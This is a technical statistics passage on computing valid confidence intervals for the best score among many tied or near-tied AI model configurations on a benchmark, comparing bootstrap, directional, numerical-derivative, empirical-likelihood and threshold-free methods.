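When exactly two configurations tie, the winner's 95% interval has 95% coverage in the limit, whatever the correlation between the two. The proof uses symmetry, and counts an error as small if it is within 1.96 of its own standard errors. Each configuration has a small error 95% of the time, so the winner's and the loser's chances of a small error must average 95%. Reversing the signs of both errors swaps the winner and the loser without changing the size of either error, and jointly normal errors are just as likely with their signs reversed. The winner and the loser therefore have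 the same chance of a small error, which must be 95%.

The same answer follows from the exact shape of the limit. *Lancaster correlation* (2023) shows that the maximum of two correlated normals with equal variances has a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided relative of the normal. Right-or-wrong scores satisfy the condition automatically at a tie, because each has variance p(1 − p). In standard-error units, the density is

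2φ(z)Φ(λz), with λ = √( (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) ),

where φ is now the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. The relation between λ and the correlation ρ comes from *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). As *Statistical applications of the multivariate skew-normal distribution* (2009) notes, the square of a skew-normal variable has the same distribution as the square of an ordinary normal one. The chance of landing between −1.96 and 1.96 is therefore the same for both.

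However, the interval misses above the true score much more often than below it. If the two columns are independent, the whole interval lies above the true score with probability 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%. It lies below only if both configurations score unusually low, which has probability 0.025², or 0.06%. At a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 3.9% and 1.1%. An ordinary 95% interval should miss 2.5% of the time on each side. The imbalance matters to anyone who uses the lower end to claim that a system scores "at least" that much. With two tied, independent configurations, that claim is wrong almost twice as often as it should be, even though the interval as a whole has the right coverage.

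The symmetry argument doesn't extend to three or more configurations, because reversing the signs swaps only the highest and the lowest. The coverage is then the probability that every error is below 1.96 standard errors, minus the probability that every error is below −1.96. For independent columns this is 0.975^K − 0.025^K. For equally correlated columns, each error splits into a shared part and an independent part, as it did in the bias formula. Given a shared part s, the errors are independent, so the coverage is

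∫ [ Φ(u(s))^K − Φ(v(s))^K ] φ(s) ds,

with u(s) = (1.96 − s√ρ)/√(1 − ρ) and v(s) = (−1.96 − s√ρ)/√(1 − ρ).

| Tied configurations (K) | Coverage at correlation 0.8 | Coverage with independent columns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 93% | 88% |
| 10 | 91% | 78% |
| 20 | 89% | 60% |
| 100 | 82% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 71% | below 0.1% |

For the 20 templates of the running example, the interval lies entirely above the true score on about 11% of benchmarks and entirely below it on about 0.1%. Adding items doesn't change these rates, because the bias and the width of the interval shrink in proportion. A developer who compares 20 tied templates on 50,000 items instead of 500 gets a much narrower interval, but it misses the true score just as often.

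With 20 independent columns, the best score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half the 2.0 points of a single score. The naive interval is therefore nearly twice as wide as the variation of the best score justifies, but it still misses 40% of the time because it is centred too high.

The naive interval's coverage of the highest true score recovers quickly when there is a gap between the leader and the rest. When one of the 20 templates is at 70% and the others are at 69%, the interval contains 70% on close to 95% of benchmarks of 500 items. Its misses are still lopsided, with the interval too high on about 4.8% of benchmarks and too low on 0.5%. With only two independent configurations, a gap of one standard error raises the coverage to 96.9%, slightly above the nominal 95%. These figures are only for the highest true score. When there is a gap, the winner's own true score can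 be lower than the highest, and the interval can miss it more often.

### Choosing from a continuous range

Some settings can take any value in a range. For example, a developer can set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The true and observed scores are then curves, μ(τ) and x̄(τ), over temperatures τ. The theory uses the supremum of a curve, the smallest number that no point on it exceeds, rather than the maximum, because a curve can approach an upper limit without reaching it.

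Cárcamo and colleagues show that the supremum of any bounded function, on any set, is directionally differentiable. If h(τ) is the nudge at temperature τ, the derivative is

φ′_μ(h) = lim as ε ↓ 0 of sup{ h(τ) : μ(τ) ≥ sup μ − ε }.

The supremum rises at a rate equal to the largest nudge among the temperatures within ε of the top, in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. The proof bounds this rate from above and below. Once the step is small enough, no temperature more than ε below the top can overtake the leaders, so the supremum rises no faster than the largest nudge within ε. At any given step size, there are also temperatures whose shortfall from the top is negligible compared with the step and whose nudges are as close as required to the limiting value, so the supremum rises at least that fast.

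Three conditions reduce this to the finite formula, with the supremum running over the exact maximisers of μ. The range of settings must be compact, which for temperatures means that it is bounded and includes its end points. The true-score curve and the limiting error curve must be continuous. And the observed curve must satisfy a functional central limit theorem, meaning that the whole error curve √n(x̄(τ) − μ(τ)), and not only its value at each separate temperature, converges to a random curve with jointly normal values. The scaled error of the best observed score then converges to the highest point of that random curve over the set of best temperatures. (If the range excludes its end points, a version for "totally bounded" sets fills them in as limits.)

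Meitz and Shapiro (2025), in *Minimax asymptotics*, use a simple condition that guarantees the functional central limit theorem on a compact range. Let F(X, τ) be the score on item X at temperature τ. It is enough that

|F(X, τ) − F(X, τ′)| ≤ ψ(X) · |τ − τ′|,

where ψ(X)² has a finite average. No item's score may change too abruptly with temperature. This is a reasonable assumption when each score is the model's exact probability of answering correctly and the temperature stays away from zero.

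The error curve never becomes continuous when the developer draws one fresh random answer to each item at each temperature, because each temperature is then a separate run with its own random variation. Assuming continuity is therefore not reasonable in this case. If every item has some minimum chance of success, infinitely many such runs would include one that answers every item correctly. A real search tries only finitely many temperatures, so the finite limit law still holds, but the inflation of the best score keeps growing as the grid becomes finer.

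The functional central limit theorem can hold even when scores change abruptly. For example, it holds when a system answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and the developer tunes that threshold, although each item's score jumps when the threshold passes the system's confidence on that item. Eichhorn and Römisch (2007), in *Stochastic Integer Programming*, treat a similar difficulty in optimisation problems where some decisions must be whole numbers. They replace continuous functions with bounded ones and show that their scoring functions form a Donsker class, a family for which the theorem holds.

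Choosing the best of infinitely many tied configurations does not necessarily inflate the score more than choosing the best of a few. Suppose the true score is the same at every temperature from 0.2 to 1, and each item's probability of success changes linearly with temperature. The observed curve is then also a straight line, so its highest point is at one of the ends. The best score over the whole range is therefore the better of the two end scores, and in the limit the naive interval covers the true score 95% of the time.

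If the curve has a single peak, the limit is normal. Cárcamo and colleagues prove that on a compact range, for continuous nudges, the supremum is differentiable in the ordinary sense exactly when there is one maximiser. The infinitely many near-ties around a smooth peak don't change this, because temperatures very close to the peak have nearly the same error as the peak itself, so choosing among them adds almost nothing in the limit.

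Sometimes a developer wants a whole curve of best scores, such as the best score over all prompts at each limit on answer length. The theorem applies at any single limit but not directly to the entire curve. Firpo, Galvao and Parker (2019), in *Uniform inference for value functions*, explain that the map from the original scores to the curve of best scores is not generally Hadamard differentiable. When the scores change slightly, the best score's rate of change can jump from one prompt's rate to another's where their curves cross, and continuous curves cannot converge uniformly to one with a jump. Firpo and colleagues instead use summaries of the curve, such as its largest absolute value, which are directionally differentiable and are enough to build a confidence band around the whole curve.

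Meitz and Shapiro extend the theory to minimax problems, where someone chooses a setting to make the worst result as good as possible. Suppose each one-unit increase in a setting lowers a system's error rate on short questions by 1 point and raises it on long questions by 1 point. If both rates are 30% at zero, the best worst-case error rate is 30%, and the two kinds of question tie. Now suppose the error rate on short questions rises by 1 point at every setting. The largest nudge to either rate is 1 point, but the developer can raise the setting by half a unit, which makes both rates 30.5%. The best worst-case rate therefore rises by only half a point.

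In this example, adapted from Meitz and Shapiro, the scaled error converges to the average of the two error rates' scaled errors. This limit is normal despite the tie because the best setting and the weights that balance the competing worst cases are both unique. The limit is typically not normal when several settings are equally good or more than one set of weights balances the worst cases. Meitz and Shapiro obtain the √n rate under two alternative sets of conditions, one of which requires the errors to be convex in the setting.

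## How is an interval for the highest true score computed?

The limit law describes the error in a best score, and an interval for the highest true score follows from it by subtraction. Let c_low be the value that the error falls below on 2.5% of benchmarks, and c_high the value that it exceeds on 2.5%. The 95% interval runs

from max x̄_k − c_high to max x̄_k − c_low.

The high percentile sets the lower end, because a score that may be c points too high has to come down by c points.

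To find the two percentiles, a developer has to know how the columns' errors vary together and which configurations tie for the highest true score. The score matrix gives a good estimate of how the errors vary together but much less information about ties, because configurations with the same true score usually have different observed scores. The available methods differ mainly in how they handle ties.

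### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap simulates a new benchmark by drawing n items with replacement from the existing ones and recomputing the scores. It works well for the average of one column, but for the best of 20 columns it gives the wrong answer when the highest true scores are tied, no matter how many items the benchmark has.

Suppose all the configurations tie. Let Z_k be the scaled error that the real benchmark put into configuration k's score, and Z*_k the further error that resampling adds. The real error of the best score is max Z_k. The bootstrap imitates it with the resampled best score minus the observed one, which is

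max(Z_k + Z*_k) − max Z_k.

Hong and Li (2018), in *The numerical delta method*, derive the same expression for a general function with a kink. The expression depends on Z, the noise already in the data, which does not shrink relative to Z* as the benchmark grows. If two templates have the same true score but one scores 2 points higher by chance, every resample starts from that 2-point lead as though it were real.

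The resulting errors are too low. The largest of a set of sums is never more than the largest first term plus the largest second term, so the bootstrap's error never exceeds max Z*_k, which has the distribution the developer wants. In the running example of 20 tied templates and 500 items, the best score is 1.7 points too high on average. Resampling doubles the variance of each column's own noise, which multiplies the average excess by √2, to 2.4 points. The bootstrap's error is the difference, which averages only 0.7 points.

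Many people use a simpler form of the bootstrap, the percentile interval, which is the middle 95% of the resampled best scores. This makes the problem worse, because selecting the best score biases it upward once on the real benchmark and again, by a smaller amount, in the resampling. With a true score of 70%, the observed best averages 71.7% and the resampled best averages 72.4%, so the interval moves up when it should move down. By a normal approximation, it contains the highest true score on only about 75% of benchmarks, compared with 89% for the naive interval.

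Fang and Santos established exactly when the bootstrap works for a directionally differentiable function φ. The condition is that

φ′(Z + h) − φ′(h)

has the same distribution for every shift h that the noise could produce. They call this translation invariance. A linear derivative obviously satisfies it, because the h cancels. They also proved the harder converse, that when Z is normal with mean zero, only a derivative that is linear on the possible values of Z will do. With normal errors, then, full differentiability is both necessary and sufficient for the bootstrap to work. As a corollary, the bootstrap fails whenever the limiting distribution is not normal.

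The bootstrap for the best score is therefore valid when a single configuration leads, but not when several tie for the lead. The phrase "on the possible values of Z" allows one exception. If the tied configurations always make identical errors, as two copies of a system with no randomness in its answers would, the maximum of their errors is the error they share, and the bootstrap works.

The theorem also shows that the bootstrap fails because of the derivative. Resampling reproduces the joint noise of the columns well, so Fang and Santos keep the bootstrap for the noise and estimate the derivative separately. They warn against taking the derivative at the observed scores. For a best score, that would normally mean treating the observed winner as the only leader, which gives the naive interval again.

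### Keeping every configuration near the lead

The derivative of the maximum depends only on which configurations tie. Fang and Santos treat two averages as tied when the gap between them is small compared with a slowly growing threshold. Extending this rule to a score matrix gives a five-step procedure.

1. Compute every configuration's average score and find the leader.
2. Subtract each other configuration's scores from the leader's, item by item. The average of these differences is the gap, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the gap's standard error.
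3. Keep the leader and every configuration whose gap is at most κ standard errors.
4. Draw n rows of the matrix with replacement and recompute the averages. Subtract each kept configuration's original average from its new one. The largest of these changes is one simulated error.
5. Repeat step 4 several thousand times. Subtract the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the simulated errors from the observed best score to get the lower and upper ends of the interval.

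Step 4 takes the largest change among the kept configurations, whereas the ordinary bootstrap takes the change in the largest score. Step 4 therefore treats a kept configuration that is 1 point behind the leader the same as the leader, because its deficit may be bad luck.

The tuning parameter κ has to grow without limit as n grows, but more slowly than √n. For a tied configuration, the gap divided by its standard error stays within a few units, so a growing threshold eventually keeps every tied configuration. For a configuration with a lower true score, the same ratio grows like √n and eventually exceeds the threshold. The probability of keeping exactly the tied configurations therefore approaches 1.

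(The 2014 text by Fang and Santos prints this condition next to a rule that compares κ with the raw gap. Taken literally, that rule would eventually keep everything, since two scores can't differ by more than 100 points. The condition suits a gap multiplied by √n. For a raw gap, Hong and Li state it correctly: the threshold must shrink to zero, but more slowly than 1/√n.)

These conditions allow very different choices. Berman and colleagues use √(log n) in one procedure, √(log log n) in another and 1.1√(2 log log n) in a third. At 500 items these are 2.49, 1.35 and 2.10. When all 20 templates of the running example tie, the first keeps between 18 and 19 of them on average, the second 10 or 11, and the third about 17. All three satisfy the theory because they grow without limit. But √(log log n) doesn't reach 2 until the benchmark has more than 10²³ items, so its unlimited growth gives little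 assurance at 500. When many configurations tie, √(log n) is the safest of the three.

### Shrinking the gaps instead

A threshold makes a sharp decision about each configuration. Hong and Li avoid it by estimating the derivative numerically, as one might estimate the slope of a curve by taking a small step along it. Let δ_k be the change in configuration k's average when the developer resamples the items. For a step size ε, the numerical derivative of the maximum in the direction of the scaled noise √n·δ is

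[ max(x̄_k + ε√n·δ_k) − max x̄_k ] / ε.

Dividing this by √n gives one simulated error in the original units. The developer repeats the calculation for many resamples and forms the interval from the percentiles as before. The step size ε has to shrink to zero as n grows, but slowly enough that ε√n grows without limit, which keeps the step much larger than the sampling error in the scores. The method requires only two evaluations of the function for each resample and no formula for the derivative.

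For a maximum, a little algebra shows what the step size does. If g_k is configuration k's observed gap to the leader, the simulated error equals

max( δ_k − g_k/(ε√n) ).

The method compares configurations by their resampling noise minus a handicap, which is the configuration's observed gap from the top score divided by ε√n. In the ordinary bootstrap, ε√n = 1, so the handicap is the whole gap. A larger step ε reduces the handicap, and with a very large step all the configurations are effectively tied. Berman and colleagues use ε = n^(−1/4), which makes ε√n equal to 4.7 at 500 items, so a template that is 2 points behind has a handicap of only 0.4 points.

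Some handicap remains even when the configurations' true scores are equal, and the correction is a little too small on any finite benchmark. In the running example, the simulated errors average 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the real errors and 0.7 for those from the ordinary bootstrap.

Hong and Li tested their intervals by simulation on a function with a single kink, which rises with slope 1.5 on one side and 0.5 on the other. With step sizes of n^(−1/6) and n^(−1/3), the coverage of their two-sided intervals was close to 95% when the true value was exactly at the kink or far from it, but was below that at some distances in between.

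Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, apply the method to a problem much like choosing the best prompt. They look for the rule for assigning people to a treatment, such as job training, that gives the worst-off part of the population the best average outcome, and they compute an interval for that average. They use the ordinary interval when a single rule is best and the numerical derivative when several may tie for best.

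### Drawing fewer items

The m-out-of-n bootstrap reduces the influence of the observed gaps by using smaller resamples. The developer draws only m rows, with replacement, from the original n and computes the best score on them. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the observed gaps matter less relative to the noise. As n grows, the tuning parameter m must grow without limit while m/n shrinks to zero.

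The best score on m items varies more than the best score on n items, so the developer has to scale the result back. One simulated error is

√(m/n) × (best score in the resample − observed best score).

The interval uses the percentiles of this quantity. With 500 items and m = 22, leaving out the factor √(m/n) would make every simulated error nearly five times too large.

Berman and colleagues use the simulated errors to correct the best score itself, but the m-out-of-n formula printed in their table of procedures omits this factor. With a total sample of 100, their smaller choice of m is 7, and the printed correction is 3.8 times the properly scaled one. They found that small values of m overcorrected badly and concluded that the method is too sensitive to its tuning parameter. If their simulations followed the printed formula, the missing factor could account for much of the overcorrection.

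In large samples, drawing m items is equivalent to using the numerical derivative with ε = 1/√m, so m = 22 and ε = n^(−1/4) give almost the same handicap at 500 items. Hong and Li note this equivalence for subsampling, a close relative that draws the smaller sample without replacement, and they describe Dümbgen's 1993 rescaled bootstrap as essentially their own method. The numerical derivative is the better choice for a benchmark because it uses full-size resamples. With only 22 items, a single answer changes the score by 4.5 points, and two templates from the running example would disagree on fewer than two items per resample, which is too little data to trust a normal approximation.

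The m-out-of-n bootstrap remains popular for harder functions. Banks, Glinnan and Komarova (2026), in *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data*, use it for the largest and smallest levels of inequality consistent with survey answers given only as ranges. Each bound is the solution of an optimisation problem and generally has kinks. They note that the ordinary bootstrap is valid where the solution is fully differentiable.

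### An interval from empirical likelihood

Berman and colleagues propose a method without resampling, based on empirical likelihood. To test whether a configuration's true score could be θ, the method gives each item a weight and looks for the weights that make the weighted average score equal θ while staying as nearly equal as possible. The further the weights have to depart from equality, the less plausible θ is. The deviance ℓ_k(θ) measures the departure. For right-or-wrong scores it has a simple form,

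ℓ_k(θ) = 2n[ x̄_k log(x̄_k/θ) + (1 − x̄_k) log((1 − x̄_k)/(1 − θ)) ].

For one configuration, the 95% interval contains every true score θ with a deviance of at most 3.84, the usual critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. An observed score of 73% on 500 items has a deviance of 2.2 from a true score of 70%, so the interval includes 70%.

If the highest true score is θ, then no configuration's true score is above θ and at least one equals it. Every configuration with an observed score above θ therefore counts as evidence against θ, and the method adds up their deviances. If all the observed scores are below θ, it uses only the deviance of the closest one. At a tie this total tends to be larger than a single deviance, and the critical value has to be larger too. For J tied configurations with independent scores, the total T has the limiting distribution

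P(T ≤ t) = 2^(−J) { Σ C(J, k) F_k(t) + 1 − [1 − F₁(t)]^J },

where the sum runs from k = 1 to J, C(J, k) is the number of ways to choose k configurations out of J, and F_k is the chi-squared distribution function with k degrees of freedom. The sum covers the cases in which k of the observed scores are above θ, and the remaining terms cover the case in which none is. The critical value is 4.245 for two tied configurations and about 19 for 20.

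The number of ties is unknown, so the method counts the configurations within κ standard errors of the leader and uses the critical value for that count. This is much like the directional procedure, with the same conditions on κ. Berman and colleagues argue that a wrong count does less harm here than in a bootstrap because it changes only the critical value, not the test statistic. Their argument is persuasive for two configurations, where the critical value is either 3.84 or 4.245. With 20 configurations, it can range from 3.84 to about 19, so a wrong count can matter a good deal.

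In their simulations of experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, the method's coverage was close to 95%, including for yes-or-no outcomes. It also did well with up to 10 treatments in data they modelled on an online testing platform. It did better than the bootstrap methods, but that is weak evidence about how it compares with the directional procedure or the numerical derivative, because the study's bootstrap intervals come from correcting the best score and then bootstrapping the whole correction again. Hong and Li need only one round of resampling, because they subtract the percentiles of the simulated errors directly.

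A larger problem for benchmarks is that the method assumes independent samples. In an experiment, each treatment goes to different people, but the configurations in a score matrix are all scored on the same items. When one tied configuration scores above its true score, the others probably do too, so large totals are more common than they would be with independent samples. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the critical value of 4.245 gives about 92% coverage for two tied configurations, and the critical value for 20 tied configurations gives about 83%. The naive interval's coverage is 95% and 89% in the same cases.

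An adaptation would give each item a single weight shared by all columns, but the critical value would then depend on the correlations, and the developer would have to simulate it. The published method suits configurations that ran on separate sets of items.

### Rows, clusters and repeated runs

The directional procedure and the numerical derivative work with shared items without adjustment if the developer resamples whole rows of the score matrix. A resample that includes a hard item twice lowers all the column averages together, just as a hard draw of items would on a real benchmark.

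Resampling each column separately would remove this correlation. In the running example, the simulated best score would then be 3.8 points too high on average, whereas the real excess is 1.7 points. An observed best of 73.0% would get an interval from 66.8% to 71.0%, which is too low and too narrow. Intervals made this way would contain the highest true score on only about 44% of benchmarks.

When items come in clusters, such as questions about one passage, the developer should resample whole clusters. A resample that includes a passage then includes all the questions about it and every configuration's answers to them. The theory of Fang and Santos covers any form of resampling that works for the scores themselves, including drawing blocks of related observations. The standard errors of the gaps must also account for the clusters. The number of clusters is a sensible replacement for n when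 setting κ or ε, because 500 questions about 50 passages may contain little more information than 50 independent items.

If a developer runs every configuration five times on each item, they should first average the five scores within each cell of the matrix, so that there is still one row per item. Resampling these rows captures the noise from both the items and the runs, because the averages vary with both. Giving each run its own row would treat the benchmark as if it had five times as many items. Resampling the runs within each item as well as the items would count part of the run-to-run noise twice.

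If only the fixed set of items matters, the developer should instead keep every item and resample the runs within each cell. With five runs per cell, this understates the variance by a fifth, which the developer can correct by multiplying the simulated changes by √(5/4).

Sometimes the runs themselves are the candidates, and the developer reports the best one. Each run is then a column. The developer can keep all the columns without applying a threshold, because the runs are exactly tied.

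Hong and Li point out that the noise can also be drawn from a normal distribution with the estimated covariance matrix, instead of being generated by resampling. For a score matrix, this means computing the covariances between the columns once, dividing them by n and drawing the changes δ_k from the corresponding joint normal distribution. This is faster than resampling and gives nearly the same answer on benchmarks with several hundred items.

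### A worked interval

Suppose the team with 20 templates and 500 items observes a best score of 73.0%. The standard error of each score is 2.05 points and the correlation between any two is 0.8, as before. (The standard error estimated from the winner's own column would be slightly smaller, 1.99 points.) The naive interval runs from 69.0% to 77.0%.

If the directional procedure keeps all 20 templates, the simulated error is very nearly normally distributed, with a mean of 1.71 points and a standard deviation of 1.90. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are therefore about −2.0 and 5.4 points. Subtracting them from 73.0% gives an interval from 67.6% to 75.0%. This interval is slightly narrower than the naive one, and its centre is 1.7 points lower.

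The result depends on how many templates the procedure keeps:

| Templates kept | Average simulated error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69.0% to 77.0% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 68.4% to 76.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 67.8% to 75.3% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 67.6% to 75.0% |

An interval that allows for only three templates is less than halfway from the naive interval to the one that allows for all 20. If all 20 templates really tie, an interval that always allows for three would have about 93% coverage, better than the naive interval's 89% but still short of 95%.

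Whether the procedure keeps three templates or 20 can depend entirely on κ. Suppose that the second and third templates scored 72.4% and 71.8%, and the other 17 all scored 70.5%. The standard error of a gap is 1.30 points. With κ = √(log n), the procedure keeps every template within 3.2 points of the leader, which is all 20. With κ = √(log log n), the limit is 1.8 points and only three remain. The same scores then lead to quite different intervals, depending on the method:

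| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.5% to 77.2% |
| Naive interval | 69.0% to 77.0% |
| Directional, κ = √(log log n) | 68.4% to 76.1% |
| Numerical derivative, ε = n^(−1/4) | 68.0% to 75.4% |
| Directional, κ = √(log n) | 67.6% to 75.0% |

The percentile bootstrap interval is shifted in the wrong direction from the naive interval. The numerical-derivative interval falls between the two directional intervals because it applies a half-point penalty to the 17 trailing templates, rather than excluding them or treating them as equals.

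All of these intervals leave out 2.5% at each end. Hong and Li also describe a symmetric interval, which extends from the observed score by the 95th percentile of the absolute simulated error in each direction. With all 20 templates kept, that is 4.8 points, so the interval runs from 68.2% to 77.8%. It is over 2 points wider than the equal-tailed interval because it is still centred on a score that is probably too high. A team that only wants to claim a minimum score for its best template needs just a lower limit. The 95th percentile of the simulated error also gives a limit of 68.2%, whereas the naive calculation gives 69.6%.

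## When do these intervals fail?

For both the directional procedure and the numerical derivative, coverage approaches 95% as the benchmark grows, with or without ties. This guarantee holds for one fixed set of true scores at a time. When the gaps between configurations are about as large as the noise, the upper end of either interval can fall below the highest true score several times as often as it should. Both methods also rely on a normal approximation, which gets worse when a developer tests very many configurations or has few items.

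### Near-ties

An interval is pointwise valid if, for every fixed set of true scores, its coverage tends to 95% as the number of items grows. The number of items needed to get close to 95% may depend on the true scores, which a developer doesn't know. An interval is uniformly valid if its lowest coverage over all possible sets of true scores tends to at least 95%. Only uniform validity ensures that some number of items is enough for coverage close to 95% or higher, whatever the true scores are.

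To study the difference, statisticians assume that the gap between two true scores shrinks as c/√n, where n is the number of benchmark items. Adding items does not make real templates more alike, but this assumption keeps the gap at a fixed number of standard errors, so it describes a near-tie on a benchmark of any size.

Suppose two configurations have independent errors, and each score has a standard error of 2.05 points on 500 items. If the threshold procedure keeps both, it puts the upper end of the interval 1.00 standard errors above the best score. That is correct for an exact tie, where the upper end is too low on 2.5% of benchmarks. But if one configuration is better by two standard errors, or 4.1 points, the upper end is too low on 13% of benchmarks. The weaker configuration rarely scores higher, so the best score has nearly the same error as the better configuration's own score.

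The threshold √(log n) doesn't prevent this. The misses occur when the leader's observed score is low by chance, which brings it close to the other score, so the procedure keeps both configurations. Adding items shifts the problem to smaller gaps. On 50,000 items, a gap of 4.1 points is 20 standard errors, and the procedure correctly drops the weaker configuration, but a gap of 0.41 points now produces the same 13%.

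The upper end can miss more often when there are more configurations. For K independent configurations, its worst miss rate approaches 0.025^(1/K) as the benchmark grows, which is 16% for two configurations and 83% for 20. The problem is milder when configurations share items, because their scores are then correlated. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.8, the limit is again about 16%. If one of those templates has a true score of 70% and the other 19 have 69%, an interval that keeps all 20 is too low on about 7% of 500-item benchmarks.

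A better threshold cannot solve this, because the data don't contain enough information to tell near-ties from ties. In the running example, the difference between two templates has a standard error of 1.30 points, so even the best rule for deciding whether the true gap is 0 or 1 point would be wrong 35% of the time. A stricter threshold also drops templates that really tie, which makes the interval's lower end too high more often. If all 20 templates tie and the interval allows for only three, this happens on about 6% of benchmarks.

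Near-ties are probably common. In the study by Aali and colleagues, for example, the top four prompting methods for o3 Mini were only 0.5 points apart. Checkpoints saved 20 training steps apart may well be closer still. Close observed scores are what near-ties in the true scores would produce, though they don't prove that the true scores are close.

### The lower end is safer

Near-ties harm the upper end because of a property of the maximum. When configuration k is Δ_k/√n away from a common value, the scaled error of the best score satisfies, in the limit,

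max(Z_k + Δ_k) − max Δ_k ≤ max Z_k.

The same inequality, called subadditivity, makes the ordinary bootstrap's simulated errors too low. The inequality's right-hand side is the error at an exact tie, so a procedure that treats near-ties as ties simulates errors that are too high.

The interval's ends come from subtracting percentiles of the simulated errors from the best score, so both are then too low. The lower end is still a safe bound, but the true value may lie above the upper end more often than it should.

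Fang and Santos prove a general version of this result for tests of whether a quantity exceeds a given value, such as whether the highest true score is above 65%. If the derivative is subadditive, the test controls its false positive rate along any smooth path of distributions that approaches a tie at the rate 1/√n. Such a test rejects exactly the values below the lower confidence limit, so the limit has the same guarantee. The result is local because it applies to one path at a time.

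Hong and Li use convexity to prove that the lower limit is uniformly valid for the maximum, provided the normal approximation for the scores themselves holds uniformly. The result also covers other convex functions that cannot change much faster than their inputs. A convex function's average slope is at least as large over a longer step as over a shorter one in the same direction. The numerical derivative takes a step of size ε, which is longer than the 1/√n scale of the sampling error, so its simulated errors tend to be at least as high as the real ones.

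Their simulations show the same asymmetry. With step sizes above 1/√n, the lower limits had at least the intended coverage for all 11 true values they tried. The upper limits fell short when the distance from the kink was between about 1/√n and ε, and so did the intervals with equal tails. For a benchmark of 500 items and ε = n^(−1/4), this range is roughly one to five standard errors. (Firpo and colleagues obtain local control for their methods for whole curves of best scores, and uniform control for some of them.)

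A developer who claims that the best template scores "at least" some amount is therefore fairly well protected against overstating the score. Someone who wants to show that no prompt in a known set raises a model above a dangerous level of skill should not use these methods, because that claim relies on the upper end of the interval.

### An interval that needs no threshold

A simple interval avoids sorting the configurations at all. Let c be the 97.5th percentile of the largest error over every configuration, max(x̄_k − μ_k), and let SE be the standard error of a single score. The interval runs

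from max x̄_k − c to max x̄_k + 1.96 · SE.

The developer computes c by resampling whole rows of the score matrix, with every configuration included, and taking the largest change in any column's average. If the standard errors differ, the upper end of the interval uses the largest standard error.

The proof that the interval covers the highest true score, m, takes two lines:

1. The best score is at least the score of the truly best configuration, so the upper end is below m only if that configuration's score is more than 1.96 standard errors too low, which has probability 2.5%.
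2. Every observed score is at most m plus the largest error, so the lower end is above m only if the largest error exceeds c, which also has probability 2.5%.

The interval therefore covers m at least 95% of the time. Whenever neither of the two unlikely events happens, it covers both m and the winner's true score, because that score is at most m and the winner's error is at most the largest error.

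Neither line depends on the gaps between the true scores, so near-ties cannot make the interval fail. The only approximations are those used to compute c and the standard error. If these hold uniformly, the interval is uniformly valid.

In the running example, with 20 templates and a best score of 73.0%, c is 5.4 points and 1.96 standard errors are 4.0 points, so the interval runs from 67.6% to 77.0%. The directional interval that keeps all 20 templates has the same lower end but stops at 75.0%. Protecting against near-ties therefore raises the upper end by 2 points. The developer would need about 800 items instead of 500 to make the safer interval as narrow as the directional one.

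The safer interval is usually wider than necessary. If all 20 templates tie, its upper end is almost never too low, and if one template is far ahead, its lower end is rarely too high. Its actual coverage is about 97% in both cases.

The interval can be much too wide when some scores are much noisier than others. Suppose the leader scores 95% on 500 items and 19 independent configurations score about 50%. The weak configurations have no chance of winning, but their scores are more than twice as noisy as the leader's, and they raise c to 6.7 points. The developer can instead divide each column's error by that column's standard error before taking the largest. The 97.5th percentile of the largest ratio is about 3.0, so the lower end is 3.0 of the winner's standard errors, or 2.9 points, below its score. The upper end can be the highest value of x̄_k + 1.96 · SE_k. By the same proof, the interval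 still covers both the highest true score and the winner's true score.

### More configurations than items

The central limit theorem for a score matrix usually assumes that the number of columns stays fixed as the number of items grows. A developer who combines 50 prompts with 40 checkpoints has 2,000 columns, but perhaps only 500 items. The full joint distribution of that many scores is hard to estimate. The interval without a threshold needs only the distribution of the largest error, which is easier to estimate.

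Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato showed how to approximate it in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012). They proved that the largest of many averages behaves approximately like the largest of many normal variables with the same covariances, even when there are far more averages than observations. Their multiplier bootstrap then simulates the largest error without computing a covariance matrix:

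1. Subtract each column's average from its scores.
2. Draw one standard normal number for every item and multiply the item's whole row by it.
3. Average each column and record the largest average.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 97.5th percentile, which is c.

Because every configuration's score on an item gets the same multiplier, the simulated errors keep the correlations between columns.

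The number of configurations affects the interval mainly through its logarithm. With independent columns, the largest of K normal errors is roughly √(2 log K) standard errors, so c grows slowly. With the running example's correlation of 0.8, c is 5.4 points for 20 templates, 6.0 for 100 and 6.6 for 1,000. Including many poor configurations therefore adds little to c, provided they are no noisier than the rest.

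The error of the normal approximation also depends on log K. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Optimal central limit theorem for bounded random variables in high dimensions*, prove that it is at most a constant times

B · (log eK)^(3/2) / (b²√n),

where B is the largest possible size of a score after rescaling each column to mean 0 and variance 1, and b² is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If B and b stay fixed, the error vanishes as long as log K grows more slowly than the cube root of n. Going from 20 configurations to 20,000 makes this bound 4.5 times larger, and about 20 times as many items would offset the increase. When B and b are fixed, no bound can have a generally better dependence on K and n, because examples with independent columns attain this rate.

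The smallest eigenvalue is a problem for benchmarks. It is 0.2 when every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.8. When two configurations always give the same answers, it is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. *High-Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation* (Lopes and Masini, 2026) removes the eigenvalue condition. It allows any correlations, including identical columns, and the approximation error still shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

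This result settled a long-standing question about how fast the error bound can shrink as the number of items, n, grows. The 2013 bound for the largest average shrank only like n^(−1/8), so halving it took 256 times as many items. Some researchers had conjectured that n^(−1/6) or n^(−1/4) was the best possible rate without restrictions on the correlations. At the new rate, halving the bound takes about four times as many items. Lopes and Masini prove a similar result for the multiplier bootstrap, but its condition is harder to meet for near-copies, which disagree on only a few items.

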